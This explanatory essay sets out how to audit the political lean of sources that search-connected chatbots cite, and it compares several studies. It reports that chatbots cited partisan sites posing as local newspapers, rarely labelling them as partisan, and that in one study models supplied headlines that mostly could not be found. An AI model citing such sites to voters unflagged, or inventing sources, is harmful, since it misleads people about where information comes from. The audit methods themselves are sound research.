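Results also depend on how much each side has published. If left-leaning outlets have 300 pages about a bill and right-leaning ones have 100, a search engine that treats all pages alike will return about 75% left-leaning pages. On a subject with little coverage, such as a single House race, a few pages from one candidate's supporters may be most of what is available.

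A chatbot can't read some web pages. A paywall may leave it with only a headline and an opening paragraph. A publisher can block *crawlers*, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI companies. A licensing deal may give one company the full text of articles that its rivals can't open. For example, a search might match ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning articles, all equally reliable. If five of the left-leaning articles are behind paywalls and the chatbot cites every article it can read, two-thirds of its citations will be right-leaning. A licensing deal with the publishers of those five articles would bring the share back to half without any change in the model.

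Paywalls can also affect the quality of the sources a chatbot cites. If the outlets that spend the most on reporting also charge for it, the chatbot will find more of the free sites that spend less.

A chatbot's link may not point to the original publisher. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* reports that chatbots cite syndicated or AI-summarised copies of articles over the originals. If a chatbot links to a web portal's copy of a Washington Post story, an audit that scores domains will record the portal's leaning instead of the newspaper's.

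### Comparing citations with the pages retrieved

To isolate the model's own selection, an evaluator can calculate what share of each side's retrieved pages the model cited. A second baseline comes from typing the same questions into an ordinary search engine. Here are invented results for 100 questions, with ten pages per question and no centrist outlets:

| | Left-leaning pages | Right-leaning pages | Left share |
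|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 550 | 450 | 55% |
| Pages the chatbot retrieved | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Pages the chatbot cited | 180 | 120 | 60% |

The model cited 60 left-leaning links for every 40 right-leaning ones. It cited 30% of the pages it retrieved from each side, so its selection did not add to the lean. Of the 10 points by which the citations departed from an even split, 5 were already present in ordinary search results and the other 5 arose when the chatbot searched.

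The chatbot's search partly depends on the model's judgement, because the model writes the queries. A model that added "New York Times" to every search would retrieve mostly left-leaning pages. If it then cited left-leaning and right-leaning pages at the same rate, comparing its citations with the retrieved pages would show no bias. The evaluator can check for this by running the model's queries through the ordinary search engine. If the results are 60% left-leaning, the wording of the queries explains the extra 5 points. If they are 55% left-leaning, the cause is more likely the chatbot's search system, including which pages it can open.

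Unequal citation rates don't prove partisan bias, since a model that cites reliable pages more often will cite one side's pages at a lower rate if a smaller share of them are reliable. The evaluator has to compare equally reliable pages from both sides, by matching or regression, and should check that they answer the question equally well.

Ranking can produce a similar false gap. If each search returns five pages from each side, but left-leaning pages hold two of the top three places, a model that always cites the top three will cite 40% of the left-leaning pages and 20% of the right-leaning ones. Some evidence suggests that rank matters in practice. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* looked at sites that appeared both in AI answers and in ordinary results for the same query. First place accounted for 23% of their appearances in Bing's results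 and 15% in Google's, more than any other position. Evaluators can account for rank by shuffling the results or, if they don't control the search tool, by comparing pages that held the same rank.

These audits require a record of what the chatbot retrieved. Miyazaki and Thompson obtained one for their study of the 2026 Senate races, and some products disclose their search steps. Where a product doesn't, the evaluator can connect the underlying model to a separate search tool. Yang describes a study that did this by combining GPT-4o with a news database, then compared it with Google News on more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries with elections. The AI tool's results leaned left only slightly less than Google News results, but they included more low-quality sources, especially for queries about right-wing parties. However, the evaluator's search tool may behave differently from the one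 in the commercial chatbot.

Earlier audits that Yang cites found that Google tends to show more left-leaning sources, so ordinary search can't be treated as a standard of fairness either. Using it as a baseline shows only how the chatbot's sources differ from search results.

### Why the main studies seem to disagree

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, from December 2025, found that the sources from every engine it tested leaned left on average. Aral and colleagues, in February 2026, found that AI search cited fewer left-leaning sources than traditional search. Both results can be true. For example, if 60% of traditional search results and 55% of AI citations are left-leaning, AI search leans left, but less than traditional search does.

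The December study sent 55,936 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode, and to Google and Bing. Most of the queries were trending American search terms from July and August 2025 or questions related to them, and 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora. On the scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), all eight engines had a mean and a median below zero. Since this includes Google and Bing, the lean can't come only from language models choosing sources.

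*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* also calls Grok the least politically neutral engine, because only 16% of its responses had an average score of zero. This is an odd test of neutrality, since an answer with one source at −0.5 fails it and an answer with sources at −8 and +8 passes. Grok also cited no websites in 82% of its responses, so the 16% figure describes a small and perhaps unusual part of its output.

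The queries covered far more than politics, with 27% about arts and entertainment and 17% about sports. The study also did not record which pages the AI engines had retrieved before choosing what to cite, but it recommends doing so in future work.

Aral and colleagues compared Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results, with the ordinary results from the same searches. They ran 11,372 real queries in seven countries in 2024, then repeated them in 2025 and extended them to 243 countries. Because the queries were the same, the choice of queries can't explain why AI Overviews shifted to the right of the ordinary results. The study compared only what users saw, so the shift could have come from either retrieval or selection. Most of the queries came from general question collections, so the shift may not hold for election queries.

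*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, from November 2025, reported how search-enabled models assessed 6,137 political claims already checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Gemini models almost never gave links, so the analysis of sources covers two versions of GPT-4o. The GPT-4o models mostly cited sites with high NewsGuard reliability scores and left-leaning audiences on DomainDemo's scale. The most common combination was a reliability score of 100 and an audience leaning of −0.3, which are PolitiFact's own scores.

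A model that is asked about a PolitiFact claim has good reason to cite PolitiFact, and 44–46% of the responses linked to the exact article, but each of those links contributes to the left-leaning average. The lean remained when the researchers removed PolitiFact, and also when they replaced NewsGuard's scores with Lin and colleagues' combined ratings. PolitiFact alone therefore doesn't explain the lean, though other fact-checkers, such as Snopes and FactCheck.org, were also among the most cited sources. The study does not establish whether the lean came from the model, the search system or a real relationship between sources' accuracy and their political leaning.

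The same study also shows that the material available to a model can affect which sources it cites. When the researchers gave the larger GPT-4o model summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the share of responses that linked to the original article rose from 46% to 59%. For the smaller version, the share rose only from 44% to 45%.

Without a record of retrieved pages, an alternative is to give models a fixed list of outlets. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to prove or disprove 12 political statements using any of ten outlets:

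- on the left, the New York Times, CNN, the Washington Post and MSNBC
- in the centre, the Associated Press, the BBC and The Economist
- on the right, Fox News, the New York Post and the Washington Examiner

Each model responded to every statement 160 times, for 1,920 responses per model. GPT-4o mini and Claude clearly favoured the left-leaning outlets, above all the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and rarely named the three right-leaning ones. Gemini showed little preference because 99.4% of its final answers named none of the ten outlets.

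These models did not search the web. Proma and colleagues looked up the headlines the models supplied and found no similar article for 97% of GPT-4o mini's and 99% of Claude's. The lookup may have missed some real articles, but most of the headlines were probably invented. The experiment therefore measured which outlets the models associate with a claim, much as asking them about outlets directly would, and is weak evidence of how they choose between real pages. The 160 repetitions also don't make up for having only 12 statements. Eight of those were false, and the models may have associated the rebuttals with the outlets most likely to have published them.

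### Signs that the search system matters

Yang analysed 366,087 citations from more than 24,000 conversations between March and May 2025, in which people compared answers from 12 search-connected models. Only 9% of the citations were to news outlets. The news citations leaned left, and few were to low-quality outlets. Yang counted an outlet as left-leaning only if its DomainDemo score was below −0.33, so CNN counted as centrist.

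Models from the same company cited very similar sets of outlets. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, similarity ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 within a company and from 0.11 to 0.58 between companies. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most, Google's cited the Indian site indiatimes.com, and Perplexity's cited the BBC. This pattern is consistent with each company's search system largely determining the sources, but models from one company may also share training methods. A firmer test would connect one model to several search systems, and several models to one system.

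Companies can't rely on users to notice a skew in the cited sources. In Yang's data, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the news sources was significantly associated with which answer people preferred.

None of these studies recorded which outlets had paywalls or licensing deals or blocked crawlers, so they can't show how much access affected citations. The December 2025 study checked crawler permissions only to exclude sites that didn't allow crawling from its analysis of page design. An evaluator could log every page that a chatbot fails to open, and track citations to outlets before and after they sign a licensing deal or change their crawler rules. If a newspaper's citations rise sharply just after a deal while those of similar newspapers stay level, better access or favourable ranking is a more likely cause than a change in the model's judgment of the newspaper.

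### Partisan sites that imitate local newspapers

Low reliability ratings are more common among outlets on the American right, so it is hard to find comparable unreliable outlets on both sides. Partisan sites that pose as local newspapers can help, because operators on both sides have built them. Since few people have heard of these sites, they also expose a weakness in search-connected models that is unrelated to name recognition.

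In September 2026 NewsGuard published an audit of seven chatbots' answers about the US elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan news site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells labels that tell users which sources are reliable, but anyone can repeat this kind of count.

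A month later, NPR tested ChatGPT on competitive House races. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that about half of the responses (19) cited a network of sites that promote Democratic candidates. Ten of the sites each back one Democrat. They belong to a group of 37 that the security firm VisionHeight identified, and NPR couldn't establish who runs them.

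One question was which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district "care about affordability". ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon for his detailed plan. The Beacon describes itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann. A site like this can do well in a search because it has a page on exactly the subject of the question, which a real newspaper may not have even if it covered the race.

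The Washington Post found something similar with the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election guide controlled by one man. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes the Post's finding that ChatGPT cited the guide in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. The title describes the owner as right-wing, which is weaker evidence of the guide's own slant. The guide also doesn't pose as a newspaper, so it isn't a close match for the Beacon.

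These figures show that opaque sites can reach voters through chatbots. They don't show that ChatGPT favours Democrats or that Copilot favours the right, because they count citations without counting how often each side's sites appeared in the search results. Consider these invented results from an audit that counted both:

| | Democratic imitations | Republican imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Times retrieved | 200 | 50 |
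| Times cited | 80 | 30 |
| Share cited | 40% | 60% |

The model cites Democratic imitations more than twice as often in total, but it is more likely to cite a Republican one when it finds one. A journalist who counts links and an evaluator who measures how often the model cites the imitations it finds would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which side it favours.

For a fair comparison, the sites need to be alike in more than their secrecy, so an evaluator could match them on the kind of race, the number of stories and how openly they disclose their owners. The questions also need balancing, because each site covers the issues that suit its candidate. Questions about affordability might bring up mostly Democratic sites, while questions about border security might bring up mostly Republican ones.

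The evaluator should include real local newspapers from the same districts, because a model that cites half of the imitations from each side treats the sides equally but still cites many unreliable sources. A model that cites 60% of the real newspapers' pages and 10% of the imitations can mostly tell them apart. A model that detects Republican imitations but misses equally obvious Democratic ones is treating the sides differently, even if it treats every honest newspaper fairly. The evaluator should also record how often the answers tell readers that a source is partisan, and compare the rates for the two sides.

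The evaluator can then test the cause by giving the model two fixed sets of search results. Both sets contain the same real newspaper stories in the same order, plus an article from an invented local site. The article promotes a Democrat in one set and is identical in the other except for the candidate's party. If the model cites the article more often in one set, differences in publishing, access and ranking can't be responsible.

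Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* shows why these outcomes need separate scores. It reports a 90% chance that a leading chatbot's answer about the midterms will be materially flawed, based on an evaluation with 12,542 responses across many subjects. A flaw could be a factual error, a clear partisan lean, a link to a foreign state-controlled outlet, or a combination of these. A chatbot that cited unreliable sources from both sides equally could therefore get the same score as one that cited reliable sources from only one side.

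### Sites that nobody has rated

The large citation studies can also miss new imitations. DomainDemo's data are too old to include a site created for the 2026 elections. Media Bias/Fact Check rated between 9% and 29% of the domains that each engine returned in the December 2025 study, and about a fifth of those in Aral and colleagues' study. Both studies left unrated sites out of their political comparisons, so a chatbot could cite the Kalamazoo Beacon in every answer without changing its measured leaning.

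If an audit has ratings for 20% of citations, and 60% of those are left-leaning, the true left-leaning share of all citations could in principle be anywhere from 12% to 92%. The real range is much narrower, because many unrated pages belong to shops, encyclopedias and other sites with no political side. But in answers about a House race, the unrated pages may be the ones that matter most. Evaluators should report what share of citations have ratings, and have people label a random sample of the unrated ones without being told which chatbot cited them.

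The results can also go out of date within weeks. In the Post's first round of tests, Claude used established voter guides from nonprofits, but by the second round it often linked to the Ballot Brief. An evaluator should run the chatbot and the ordinary search on the same day, save copies of the pages, and repeat the audit as the election approaches. If the model version stays the same while the retrieved pages change, a new lean in the citations probably came from the search.
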